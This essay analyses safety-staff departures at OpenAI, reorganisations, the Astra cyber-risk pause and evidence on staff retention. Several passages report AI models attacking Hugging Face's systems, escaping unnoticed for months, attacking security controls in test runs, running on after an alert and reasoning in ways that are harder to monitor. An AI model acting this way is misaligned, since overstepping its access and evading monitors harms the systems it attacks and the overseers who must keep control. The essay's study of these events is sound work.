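Even an exact count of safety staff would not show how much work they had to do. Suppose a lab doubles its safety staff from 100 to 200 while the time between launches falls from six months to six weeks. It then has 1,200 person-weeks for each launch, down from 2,600. Something like this may have happened at OpenAI. In July 2026 its chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff that release cycles had "come down greatly", according to a memo obtained by Wired reporter Zeff.

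Published research gives a mixed picture. In December 2023 the Superalignment team published *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, which tested whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising a system more intelligent than they are. Seven of the twelve authors had left OpenAI by the following August. But two who stayed, Bowen Baker and Leo Gao, went on to study chain-of-thought monitoring, in which one model reads another's written reasoning to catch misbehaviour. Their paper came out in March 2025, with Madry as a co-author eight months after he lost the top job at Preparedness. By 2026 this kind of monitoring was one of OpenAI's main safeguards, so useful research did continue. We can't know what the seven who left would have produced with the computing power they wanted.

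Counting papers is also a problem because labs restrict what their staff publish. Brundage gave such limits as one reason for leaving. Fortune (2024) reported that Altman had rebuked Helen Toner, then a board member, for co-writing a paper that implicitly criticised the company.

The clearest decline was in testing time. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days. Testers had six months with GPT-4 before its 2023 release, and one told the newspaper that some dangerous capabilities emerged only after two months. OpenAI replied that the description wasn't fair and that its practices were still "really rigorous", according to *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*. Automation speeds up some tests, so less time needn't mean worse testing, but it can't help much with problems that people notice only after using a model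 for weeks.

Some of OpenAI's launch reports were also missing or late that spring. The company released GPT-4.1 without one, saying it was not a frontier model. It had released Deep Research, which the eventual report did class as a frontier model, weeks before publishing that report. Disclosure later improved. OpenAI admitted when it launched GPT-5.6 in July 2026 that the model misbehaved in worrying ways that earlier models had not. It also published three statements about the dangers of its next model, Astra, before releasing it.

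OpenAI's Preparedness Framework became weaker in some places and clearer in others. The first version, from December 2023, committed OpenAI to testing models that staff had deliberately trained further to be good at a risky task, such as bioengineering. These tests help estimate what a skilled attacker could get out of a stolen model. The second version, from April 2025, dropped this commitment and stopped tracking persuasion as a risk. It also let OpenAI relax its requirements if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It did, however, describe in more detail who makes safety decisions. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, was happy overall to see an update but accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments".

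The *AI Safety Index*, an outside assessment, suggests the opposite. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, publishes the index. A panel of experts grades AI companies on the American college scale, where 4 is an A.

| Edition | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 1.32 (D+) | 2.13 (C) | 1.55 (D+) |
| July 2025 | 2.10 (C) | 2.64 (C+) | 1.76 (C−) |
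| December 2025 | 2.31 (C+) | 2.67 (C+) | 2.08 (C) |

OpenAI's score rose 0.99 points in a year, almost twice as much as either rival's, in the same year it cut testing time. This doesn't show that losing safety staff helped. The panel and the questions changed between editions, and the graders relied mostly on public documents and the companies' own answers, so a lab can raise its score by publishing more. The first edition also came out after nearly half the AGI safety staff had left, so there is no score from before those departures.

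### Why a comparison over time can't isolate the exits

The change in a lab's safety work after a cluster of departures has three parts:

$$\text{after} - \text{before} = E + C + T$$

An outsider sees only the total of three effects. $E$ is the effect of losing the people, $C$ is the direct effect of whatever made them leave, and $T$ is the effect of everything else that changed, such as the lab's growth or stronger competition.

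At OpenAI, $C$ may well have been large. The Superalignment team couldn't get the computing power it wanted, which would have held back its research even if everyone had stayed. Suppose the shortage alone cut the team's output by 30% and the exits cut it by a further 10% of the original level. Anyone who simply compared output before and after would attribute the full 40% loss to the exits, four times their real effect.

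Comparisons with other labs can help show whether safety work weakened because of pressures across the industry. In spring 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which many people considered the most capable model of the time, and weeks later it had still not published a safety report on it. Google had no comparable run of safety resignations by then, so competition is a likelier explanation than departures for late and missing reports at both Google and the lab that lost staff. But this comparison can't separate the effect of the departures from the effect of the conditions that led people to leave, because both occurred at the same lab.

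The evidence is not necessarily all negative. In May 2024, within two weeks of Leike's public criticism, OpenAI created a Safety and Security Committee to make recommendations to the board. Altman was a member at first, but he had left by September, when Kolter became chair. This made the committee more independent of management, perhaps partly because the resignations had embarrassed the company. But the committee had turnover too, and by April 2025 only two of its five original technical leaders still had the same or similar jobs at OpenAI.

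### The reorganisation of 2026

OpenAI's Preparedness team had already lost two heads when Altman advertised for a new one in December 2025. Tang reported in *OpenAI fills safety job listed at US$555,000 with Anthropic hire* that Altman announced the appointment on 3 February 2026. The new head, Dylan Scandinaro, came from a safety team at Anthropic, and Altman called him "by far the best candidate", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*. Scandinaro wrote that there was a lot to do and "not much time to do it", and he held the job for about five months.

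Altman meanwhile gave up direct oversight of safety to focus on raising money and building data centres. He handed the safety teams to Chen and the security teams to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. This comes from Intelligibberish's *Sam Altman Hands Off AI Safety to Build Data Centers*, a second-hand account of a report by The Information.

In July Chen merged OpenAI's safety teams with research. They would now report to Mia Glaese, the head of alignment, who became vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems since 2024, told staff he was leaving, and Saachi Jain replaced him on an interim basis. In a memo, Chen justified the merger by saying that more frequent launches had created "bigger coordination challenges around safety". According to The Next Web, this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation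 under a research lead.

The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team. OpenAI denied this on 18 August and said that the leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risk, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) corrected an earlier story and said the only change was that Scandinaro had been removed as the team's head. He now studies the implications of self-improving AI. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report when The Next Web updated its article on 18 August.

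The three specialists who report to the head of safety could be a team or what remains of one. If the denial is accurate, The Next Web's original claim that no single team has the whole picture is slightly too strong, because Jain presumably does. But she also runs the rest of safety systems, whereas Scandinaro focused only on catastrophic risks. The change may also have been smaller than "disbanded" suggests, since a spokesperson had said as early as April 2025 that preparedness work was spread across several teams.

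Sandhini Agarwal's departure from OpenAI in July 2026 drew less notice but could matter more. In April 2025 she chaired the Safety Advisory Group, the staff committee that judges which safeguards a model needs. The chair was supposed to change every year, so she may have already handed over the role. But OpenAI had not named the committee's members in the Framework, so outsiders couldn't tell who would make these judgements after she left.

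Some staff were unhappy with the repeated changes. One person told the Financial Times of "a bubbling sense of anxiety" that the company wasn't focused enough, according to Calcalist's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*. Axios mentions a Wired report that the teams aligning OpenAI's most powerful models were going through a messy reorganisation.

### Should safety staff work inside research?

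Chen argues for the merger by saying that safety staff should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions. A team that works with the people training a model knows it better and can change how it learns, while a team that first sees it just before launch can do little except approve it or ask for a delay. A separate team can also become a place where colleagues send warnings to be filed and forgotten, as The Next Web describes.

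The case against the merger concerns disputes between safety and research over whether a risk justifies a delay. If the heads of both departments report to the chief executive, a serious dispute has to reach him, and other people will probably hear about it, whereas a vice president who oversees both departments can settle it herself. At OpenAI, the point where the two reporting lines meet moved down twice in 2026, first from Altman to Chen and then from Chen to Glaese, who reports to Chen according to aidatumpoint's *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*. A safety researcher can still take a concern to the Safety Advisory Group or the board's committee, but may have to bypass several managers.

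The argument that a separate team sees the whole picture is harder to judge. When OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, they used hacking skills to do something nobody had authorised, so a specialist in either hacking or alignment might have understood only half of the problem. But having a separate team evidently didn't give everyone a complete view. The models had been getting out for months before anyone noticed, while the Preparedness team still existed. A former employee also recalled that safety procedures in the earlier period were "very siloed" and that it was never clear what the company had promised or whether it had kept its word.

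Research on banks offers some support for independence. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), Ellul and Yerramilli scored American bank holding companies on the strength and independence of their risk management. Banks with higher scores before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans and performed better during it. Cautious banks may both appoint strong risk managers and lend more carefully, so this doesn't prove that independence caused the difference. Much of the score also reflected the risk officer's standing, such as whether they were among the best-paid executives, so a separate department with a junior head would not have scored well.

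Before the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, NASA's shuttle managers were responsible for the schedule and also decided when to waive technical requirements. The accident investigators recommended giving those waiver decisions to an engineering authority with no responsibility for schedule or cost.

A lab could follow both arguments by placing the people who build safeguards with the researchers and having a separate group decide whether the safeguards are good enough. OpenAI formally has something like this arrangement, because the Safety Advisory Group and the board's committee still exist. How well it works depends on whether those bodies have staff who can check what the researchers tell them.

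### The pause over Astra

Soon after the merger, OpenAI had to apply its rules to a much more dangerous model. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems given only a goal. OpenAI stopped internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules.

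On 18 August, OpenAI gave more detail in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had halted reinforcement learning, training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI had never before paused any AI development in response to safety concerns, and its Preparedness Framework had committed it to pausing development at the Critical level.

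OpenAI also put more resources into monitoring, which by its estimate added about 20% to the computing power that the monitored models used. It had once promised Superalignment the same percentage, but of a different and presumably larger total. The new procedure gives safety staff some authority too. When the system raises its most serious alarm, safety, security and research staff have 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to stop the activity. The safeguards still didn't always work. David Robinson later described a model that kept running after an alert.

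On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was Critical, but that its safeguards were now good enough for release. It had restarted the large training run four days earlier. At first, only a small group of testers would have access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities. Astra refused 91.5% of test requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also built a test from the Hugging Face incident to see whether models would attack the surrounding security systems when they couldn't solve a task. Sol attempted such attacks in 56% of runs without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did.

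A lab's staff turnover is a poor guide to whether it will keep its safety rules. A safety threshold delayed OpenAI's most capable model after two years of departures. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic, which loses a smaller share of its staff, had dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally.

It's still unclear how much credit the new organisation deserves. OpenAI judged its own safeguards, and it declared them sufficient while it was still running a new round of attacks on them. It hasn't said who decided on the pause. The Hugging Face incident had also given it strong reasons to stop and repair its systems, so we don't know whether it would have paused if a test result had been the only evidence of danger.

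The rule was older than the reorganisation. OpenAI wrote the Framework while Madry led Preparedness and revised it with help from Candela and Robinson, and none of the three was still in that line of work by October 2026. The pause may therefore be partly due to rules that earlier staff wrote. Chief scientist Jakub Pachocki spoke of "an incredible feeling of urgency" at the August briefing covered in Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The next revision is also important because the people now rewriting the rules will have to do it without most of those who led the earlier work.

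OpenAI then dismissed people who had worked on one of Astra's main safeguards. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter from Korbak, Wang and Balesni to the company's oversight bodies, describes their work there. Korbak had been trying to find out why the reasoning of Astra-class models had become harder to monitor, which matters a great deal if monitors depend on reading it. Balesni had also worked on this monitoring. Wang had helped lead the work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Their account naturally favours them, and other researchers may have taken over their work. If no one did, a count of three exits from about 200 people would badly understate the loss.

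### Where the people went

What a lab loses may still be useful elsewhere. How useful depends partly on what the person's new job lets them see and decide.

| Destination | Examples from OpenAI | Access to unreleased models | Say over launches |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new lab | Founders of Anthropic; Sutskever | The new lab's own | Yes, at the new lab |
| A rival lab | Leike, to Anthropic | The rival's | Depends on the job |
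| An outside evaluator | Beth Barnes, to what became METR | Whatever labs allow | None |
| A government institute | Paul Christiano, to the US AI Safety Institute | Usually by agreement with labs | Usually none |
| A non-profit | O'Keefe, to the Institute for Law & AI | Usually none | None |
| Other work at OpenAI | Madry, Candela | Yes | Probably less than before |

Anthropic is the largest example. Its founders left OpenAI partly because they feared it was putting commercial success ahead of safety, according to Fortune (2025). At Anthropic they had models to study and could decide when to release them. They also influenced other labs. Anthropic published a policy that tied its safeguards to its models' dangerous capabilities in September 2023, three months before OpenAI published the first Preparedness Framework. This influence was probably good for the field. But the founders also created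 a competitor, which by 2026 was one of OpenAI's main reasons to hurry. Whether the field gained overall depends on how much the extra competition sped up dangerous work, which nobody has a good way to measure.

Moves between existing labs mostly redistribute safety capacity. When Leike went to Anthropic, OpenAI lost a leader of alignment research, and when Scandinaro moved from Anthropic to OpenAI, Anthropic lost a safety specialist. The field gains if the new employer gives someone more computing power or listens to them more. It can also gain if the knowledge they bring helps the new lab avoid the old one's mistakes. If they have less influence than before, or lose the job after five months, the field may have gained nothing.

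Staff who leave a lab can still contribute to its safety years later, for example by evaluating its models. Barnes left OpenAI in 2022 to set up a testing group at a non-profit founded by Christiano, another former OpenAI researcher. The group tested GPT-4 before its release and later became METR, which helped investigate the Hugging Face incident. Christiano later led safety work at the US AI Safety Institute and joined OpenAI's board in 2026, so he now has more formal power over the company than he had as a researcher. OpenAI has also gained people from other organisations. Before working there, Korbak was at Anthropic, Wang led a team at the UK's AI security institute and Balesni helped found Apollo Research, an independent evaluator.

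Reassignment can hurt the field of AI safety more than resignation does. Candela stayed at OpenAI but moved to a team that applies AI to healthcare, where he jokingly called himself an "intern", whereas Madry moved to a job on AI reasoning that still included safety as a related part.

Lawfare argued in 2024 that few places were better than OpenAI for safety work, because it had the best systems to study and staff there could warn others about a dangerous one. It concluded that people who really feared AI would leave only if they believed the company had given up on safety. That seems too strong, because a researcher may have good models but too little computing power to study them, or may give a warning that nobody acts on. Such a person could do more good elsewhere even if OpenAI still took safety fairly seriously. But Lawfare was right that they couldn't easily find the same access to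 systems, or the same chance to warn about them, at another organization.

Departing staff can continue some kinds of safety work elsewhere, but not all. Someone who develops a better way to detect deception can publish it from a university or a non-profit, and every lab can use it. They may be able to publish more than before, as Brundage hoped to. But someone whose main contribution was to argue in launch meetings that a model wasn't ready can't do that from outside, and joining a rival's launch meetings doesn't help if the worrying model is OpenAI's.

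Outside evaluators may also find it harder to get access as models become more dangerous. OpenAI said it would choose government agencies and safety organisations to test Astra, and that it would recommend security measures to outside testers who ran the riskier evaluations. These precautions are sensible for a model that can break into well-protected systems, but a small non-profit may struggle to afford the security measures. Buying access to the released model wouldn't help, because OpenAI restricted the abilities an evaluator would most want to test.

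## Which retention measures could slow a cascade?

A lab can try to prevent the first exit, make that exit less likely to lead to others, or limit the damage each exit does. For a safety team, the most useful measure is probably to keep promises about computing power and authority, though there is more research on pay. Nobody has tested any retention measure on AI safety staff.

Which of the three aims matters most depends on how contagious exits are. If $N$ people leave for reasons of their own, each exit causes $R$ more on average, and each does damage $D$, then

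$$\text{total damage} \approx \frac{N}{1-R} \times D$$

Halving $N$ or $D$ always halves the total. Halving $R$ cuts the total by only 13% if $R$ is 0.23, as in the retail chain, but by 67% if $R$ is 0.8. Halving $R$ reduces the total more than halving the first exits only if $R$ is above two-thirds.

### Shares that keep people, and shares that free them

AI labs pay staff largely in shares that vest over time, and anyone who resigns gives up the unvested part. OpenAI's stock pay averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025, according to Fortune (2026).

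Start-ups have traditionally made new hires wait a year for the first quarter of their shares. *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees* (Walker, 2025) describes this "cliff" as a decades-old retention mechanism. *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (Bloomberg, 2025) reports that OpenAI shortened the cliff to six months in April 2025 and decided to end it that December. Jacob Coxon told Mills that in September 2026 new staff at Anthropic still had to wait six months.

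OpenAI gave up one retention tool, its vesting restriction for new hires, so that they would take risks without fearing dismissal before they received any shares, according to *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction* (Nusca, 2025). For safety staff, one such risk is objecting to a launch in their first months.

Even very large sums don't keep everyone. In 2024 Google paid $2.7 billion for a licensing deal that brought back Noam Shazeer, who co-invented the architecture behind today's language models. He left again within two years, according to 钛媒体's *全网吹爆Noam加盟，但OpenAI的亏损账单又厚了一页* (2026). High pay may also attract people whom a rival can later outbid. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, reportedly warned staff that a growing number of people were joining for the money and not the mission, according to 新智元's *Anthropic CEO急了* (2026).

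Staff at a private company may owe tax on their shares before they can sell any, so labs arrange share sales. *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026) reports that OpenAI held at least eight in five years, which brought its employees more than $9 billion. These sales remove a grievance, but they also give staff the money to leave.

Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 did the same on a larger scale. Current and former staff, and directors and officers other than the founders, could sell up to 315 million shares from the first day of trading, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). At the offering price of $83, those shares were worth about $26 billion. The filing limited these first sales to 10% of the group's restricted securities, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026). Insiders can sell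 more on four dates between 15 December and 2 February. If several safety researchers resign soon after one of those dates, the shared date will be a more likely explanation than contagion.

### Why a raise for one person can cost the lab another

Retention awards, which are extra payments for staying until a certain date, usually go to the few people a lab most fears losing. This can backfire if their colleagues find out.

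The best evidence comes from a large American retailer that raised wages after the federal minimum wage went up in 1996 and 1997. It sorted staff into pay bands 15 cents wide and moved everyone in a band to the same new wage. In Bunker's example from *What workers leaving their jobs tells us about the US economy*, someone earning $4.54 an hour got a much smaller raise than a colleague earning $4.55. The gap between them grew from one cent to ten cents, or about 2% of the average wage.

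*Fairness and Frictions* (Dube, Giuliano and Leonard, 2018) used these arbitrary gaps to measure how people react to their colleagues' pay. For each 1% rise in colleagues' pay, exits rose by about 20% over three months, 9% over six months and 3% over nine. Much of the effect was on when people left. The typical employee stayed about nine months after the raise, and left a month sooner if colleagues had all received ten cents more.

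Staff reacted mainly to colleagues who already earned more than they did, which suggests they resented unfairness. When everyone got a similar raise, departures changed little, although that estimate is imprecise. An equal raise for a whole safety team might therefore cost a lot and prevent very few departures.

Suppose a retention award cuts one researcher's chance of leaving this year from 30% to 15%. If nine colleagues hear about it and each one's chance of leaving rises from 20% to 22%, the award prevents 0.15 exits on average but causes 0.18.

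The shop staff earned around $5 an hour, so these numbers aren't a reliable guide to how people with millions in shares would behave. But the resentment isn't limited to low-paid workers. Dube and colleagues cite an experiment at the University of California, where employees who learned that they earned less than their peers became less satisfied and more likely to look for another job. Raises may cause less resentment if they come with new duties, as the raises after the sudden deaths at German firms did.

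### Job embeddedness

Employees who are strongly embedded, meaning that they fit their jobs and have close ties at work, are less likely to leave. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2012) confirmed this across 65 samples with 42,907 people in *When and how is job embeddedness predictive of turnover?* Felps and colleagues found that coworkers' embeddedness was also linked to whether a person left, so raising embeddedness might both prevent a first departure and make it less likely to lead to others.

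But none of this shows that a lab can reduce turnover by raising embeddedness. QIC-WD's *Job Embeddedness* (2020), a research summary for child welfare agencies, found no studies that had tested this. It lists the usual suggestions, such as work parties, committees and flexible hours, but says they are untested. The closest test is a later experiment, *Improving Workplace Climate in Large Corporations* (Alan, Corekcioglu and Sutter, 2023), which randomly chose which of 20 Turkish companies would receive training in considerate behaviour, especially for leaders. Fewer employees left the companies that received it.

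Ties to colleagues also do less to retain people during a cluster of departures, because those ties disappear when the colleagues leave. Good colleagues can even make someone easier to poach. In *The impact of energizing interactions on voluntary and involuntary turnover* (2016), a four-year study of an IT department, Parker and Gerbasi argue that energising colleagues make people want to stay but also improve their work, which makes leaving more likely.

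### Promises of computing power and authority

If several people are about to leave for the same reason, removing that reason prevents several first exits at once. If exits at OpenAI in 2024 were as contagious as at the retailer, removing the shared reason would have cut the 14 AGI safety exits to about five, because the people who left for that reason would have stayed, and so would those who followed them. Stopping all contagion would have cut the total only to 11. If $R$ was 0.5, the two remedies would have been about equally effective, with eight exits after removing the shared reason and seven after stopping contagion.

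*The Impact of Psychological Contract Breach on Work-Related Outcomes* (Zhao, Wayne and colleagues, 2007) combined 51 studies and found that people who thought their employer had broken its promises were less satisfied, less committed and more inclined to leave. It found no reliable link with whether they actually left. Safety staff might react more strongly, since they can't do their work without computing power and can easily find another job.

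A promise also has to be clear enough to keep. OpenAI's 20% pledge didn't specify how much Superalignment should get each year. A better pledge would set an amount for each quarter, let the team see what it received and name the executive who must explain any shortfall. A promise of authority would specify who can delay a launch by objecting, and who can overrule them. A lab will be most tempted to break such promises when a rival is ahead, which is also when safety staff are most likely to be watching. No promise about resources would have kept someone like Coxon, who objected to the race itself.

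### The first weeks after an exit

In Stehlík's data, others were more likely to quit for months after a manager left, so a lab should have a deputy who already knows the executives and give that person the leader's access on the day the leader goes. No experiment has shown that a quick succession prevents exits, and it may fail because the natural successor often shares the leader's reasons for leaving.

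A candid explanation of a departure can affect what colleagues infer from it. Greenberg (1990), in *Employee Theft as a Reaction to Underpayment Inequity*, studied factories where a manufacturer had temporarily cut pay by 15%. Theft and resignations were much higher at the factory where managers gave a short, unhelpful explanation than at the one where they explained the cut at length and with regret.

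For a safety team, candour should include sharing what the remaining staff have seen. In the earlier example of an informational cascade, the third person left despite having seen a manager delay a launch. If she tells the fourth person about the delay before leaving, and he has seen something similar, he should put the chance that the lab ignores warnings at about 36%, so he stays and the cascade stops.

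An honest discussion can slow a cascade only if the lab does listen to warnings. If it doesn't, the discussion will speed up the exits, and probably should. Colleagues also need some reason to believe the official account. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, notes that for now the labs alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. After a disputed dismissal, staff may know little more than the public does. A lab could let the departing employee correct the announcement before sending it out.

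Managers should also talk individually with the leaver's closest collaborators, with peers of similar standing and, if a leader left, with everyone who worked under that leader. *Middle Managers, Personnel Turnover, and Performance* (Friebel, Heinz and Zubanov, 2022) tested a broader version of this at a retail chain. The chief executive asked randomly selected shop managers to do what they could to reduce quits. Quits fell by a fifth to a quarter for nine months, and the effect returned after a reminder. These managers spent more time on their staff and less on customers.

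The effect of a peer's exit fades quickly, so managers should talk with the remaining staff within the first few weeks. A shop manager can often solve a problem by changing someone's shifts, but a safety team's manager may have no power over computing time or launch dates. A sympathetic talk that changes nothing could confirm a researcher's doubts.

### Limiting the damage

*Paired responsibility* means that at least two people can run each test and explain its history. In the hypothetical team of eight, adding a third person for each procedure greatly reduced the loss from simultaneous exits. But learning a colleague's test takes time away from new work, so a lab might use paired responsibility only for tests that can stop a launch. It might also avoid pairing close friends, who are more likely to leave together.

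Handovers have better evidence, though it comes from hospitals. *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program* (Starmer, Spector and colleagues, 2014) followed nine hospitals that taught doctors a standard way to pass on patients at the end of a shift. Medical errors fell by 23%. That figure doesn't apply directly to AI labs, because a safety researcher may have to pass on years of judgement rather than a few facts about each patient. But the programme shows that a fixed procedure can work better than an improvised conversation, even among experts.

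A lab could also pay leavers to finish a handover, and offer more if they space out their departures. Unlike a retention award, this doesn't require anyone to stay. It won't work for someone the lab has just dismissed, or for someone who thinks helping would make a dangerous launch easier.

Written decision records preserve the reasons behind a choice. Software engineers often use a short form that lists the context, the decision and its expected consequences. A safety team would add the test results that people distrusted, the objections and the promises made in response to them. Staff may write less frankly if they expect a court to read the record, which is a realistic worry at a company with as many lawsuits as OpenAI.

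Leavers can also stay on as paid advisers, but the lab then needs an agreement on which questions they may answer. Those who join a rival may be able to answer very few. Some leavers return. Lilian Weng, who led safety systems at OpenAI until November 2024, announced in July 2026 that she was leaving the start-up she had co-founded. According to 新智元, reports that she had rejoined OpenAI appeared two days later. But she went back to lead research on self-improving AI, so the safety team may not have regained its former leader.

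| Measure | What it acts on | Evidence outside AI labs |
|---|---|---|
| Managers' attention to staff | First exit and link | Randomised experiment in shops |
| Training in considerate behaviour | First exit and link | Randomised experiment in companies |
| Fair pay among peers | First exit and link | Natural experiment in shops |
| Full explanation of bad news | Link | Experiment in factories |
| Standard handovers | Damage | Before-and-after study in hospitals |
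| Embeddedness, quick succession | First exit and link | Correlations only |
| Kept promises | First exit | Correlations, mainly with the wish to leave |
| Vesting, share sales | First exit | Common practice, with no test found here |
| Paired responsibility, decision records, paid advisers | Damage | Mostly theory |

### Does money buy silence?

A researcher with millions in unvested shares may stop arguing and stay until the shares vest. Turnover would then look good even as the lab became less able to act on warnings. After resigning, Coxon told Mills, "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". His former colleagues still had that incentive, though it may not have affected what they said.

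Organisational researchers call people who want to leave but feel unable to "reluctant stayers". *Job embeddedness and voluntary turnover in the face of job insecurity* (Peltokorpi and Allen, 2024) builds on the idea that employees differ both in how much they want to leave and in how much control they have over leaving. A turnover rate does not distinguish reluctant stayers from people who love their jobs. If reluctant stayers look for other jobs, they may also unsettle their colleagues, as the bank study by Felps and colleagues suggests.

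Being tied to a job may not make people quiet. *Decoding Job Embeddedness*, a review of 250 articles, starts from the expectation that embedded employees speak up more, partly to protect their position. But people who want to protect their position will probably suggest improvements more readily than they'll tell executives to cancel a launch. The public criticism by Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks before Anthropic's listing is a better counterexample.

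The form of pay probably matters more than the amount. People who leave or get fired lose their unvested shares, so objecting puts their money at risk. Shares they already own and can sell make objecting easier, because a researcher with enough savings can afford to lose the job. Fast vesting and regular share sales may therefore keep fewer people but leave the rest freer to object. This holds only if the company can't take back vested shares, which OpenAI threatened to do in its old exit agreements.

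The ability to leave also gives staff bargaining power. Lovely (2026) reported in *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down* that staff pressure led Greg Brockman to drop half of a $50 million political pledge, amid fears that people would leave for Anthropic. If OpenAI had made leaving unaffordable, its staff would have had less influence over him. Formal ways to complain may replace some of the influence that staff get from a credible threat to resign.

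### What to measure besides turnover

A lab that rewards managers only for low turnover gives them a reason to keep people quiet and comfortable. It could also track:

- **Computing power received**, as a share of what the lab promised the safety team each quarter.
- **Warnings and their results**, including how long executives took to answer and how many warnings changed a launch. A fall in the number of warnings is ambiguous, because the models may have become safer or the staff more discouraged.
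- **Procedures that only one person can run**, which would reveal the damage from a cluster before the next exit.
- **Reluctant staying**, through an anonymous question such as "Would you still work here if all your shares vested tomorrow?" An outside firm should collect the answers, since a small team can easily guess who wrote what.

None of these directly measures whether the team can still find a dangerous flaw, but a lab can test that by planting one. Airport security similarly projects images of fake weapons into X-ray scans to see whether screeners notice. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it, which three of them did.

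A lab could repeat such an exercise every six months and after any cluster of departures, planting a new flaw that is about as hard to find each time. If it doesn't tell the executives which flaws are planted, it can also see whether the team's warning reaches them and whether they stop the launch.

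## Does giving safety staff a voice keep them?

Safety staff are probably more likely to stay if they can object to what their lab is doing, but only if someone with the power to act on objections sometimes does. Studies of hospitals, unions and restaurants support this, though nobody has tested it at an AI lab. By late 2026, California required the largest labs to accept anonymous warnings and pass them to their directors. It did not require labs to act on the warnings, and it did not protect staff who took a concern to an outside safety organisation. That gap mattered in October, when OpenAI dismissed three researchers in a dispute partly about such contacts.

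### Hirschman's argument

The economist Albert Hirschman wrote in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that when an organisation gets worse, its members or customers can leave it (exit) or try to change it from inside (voice). Managers can learn from departures that something is wrong, but complaints also let them identify the problem.

Voice can replace exit because someone who expects to improve the organisation has a reason to stay. But leaving has a fairly certain result, whereas a complaint may achieve nothing. A simple formula, which is not Hirschman's own, shows how this affects the decision. Let $V$ be the value to a researcher of working at a lab that fixes the problem, $W$ the value of working at one that doesn't, and $O$ the value of the best job elsewhere. Speaking up costs $c$ in time, strained relations and the risk of dismissal. If managers act with probability $p$, staying to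 speak up is better than leaving when

$$pV + (1-p)W - c > O, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > \frac{O + c - W}{V - W}$$

Suppose $V$ is 100, $W$ is 40 and $c$ is 5. With an outside job worth 50, the researcher should stay if there is more than a 25% chance that managers will act. If a rival offers a job worth 70, the chance must exceed 58%, and if the job is worth 90, it must exceed 92%. The researcher therefore needs far more confidence in the lab to turn down a better offer, even if the lab listens as well as it did before.

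The formula treats the decision as final. Hirschman pointed out that people can speak up first and leave later, while those who leave usually give up the chance to speak from inside. This is a reason to speak up before leaving, at least if the outside offer won't expire.

Hirschman began with the puzzle of why the Nigerian railways stayed inefficient although lorries competed with them. He argued that competition had taken away the customers who would have complained most, while public funding meant that managers hardly felt the lost revenue. He saw the same danger in state schools. The parents who care most about quality notice a decline early and would be the most effective critics, but they are the first to move their children to a private school.

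People who are loyal to an organisation stay longer when it declines, which gives their complaints time to work, and their threats to leave are taken seriously because they clearly want to stay. But loyalty can also delay both leaving and complaining, because someone who gave up a lot to join, or who badly wants to believe in the organisation, may be slow to notice that it is getting worse.

### A team whose members have other offers

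Strong demand for AI researchers puts safety teams in a similar position to those schools. The people who best understand a model are likely to find the most to object to and to be the ones rivals most want to hire. If a team of ten loses the three people who raise 60% of its objections, an executive may think the remaining seven are easier to work with.

Hirschman argued that people can't fully leave an organisation whose output affects everyone. A railway customer who switches to lorries no longer suffers from late trains, but a safety researcher who leaves a lab still lives in a world with that lab's models. Researchers may therefore stay longer than their job offers would suggest, because they fear that things would get worse without them.

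Hirschman also described how this reasoning can go wrong. Several senior American officials who opposed the Vietnam War stayed in government because they believed they could do more good there. Drawing on an account by James Thomson, a former official, Hirschman explained how the administration had tamed them. It gave the dissenter a recognised role, so that everyone could feel they had heard the other side. Colleagues could then easily discount the dissenter's objections because they knew them in advance. A safety team that objects to every launch but never stops one could end up in the same role.

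People who leave a lab can still speak in public, as Jacob Coxon did, but with less access and often under confidentiality agreements.

### What studies of voice and quitting found

In *Employee Voice and Employee Retention*, Spencer (1986) counted the ways employees at 111 American general hospitals could raise a problem, such as grievance procedures, suggestion schemes and meetings with management. Hospitals that offered more of them kept more of their staff, with or without a union. But the count doesn't show what happened to the complaints, and a well-run hospital may have both more procedures and better working conditions.

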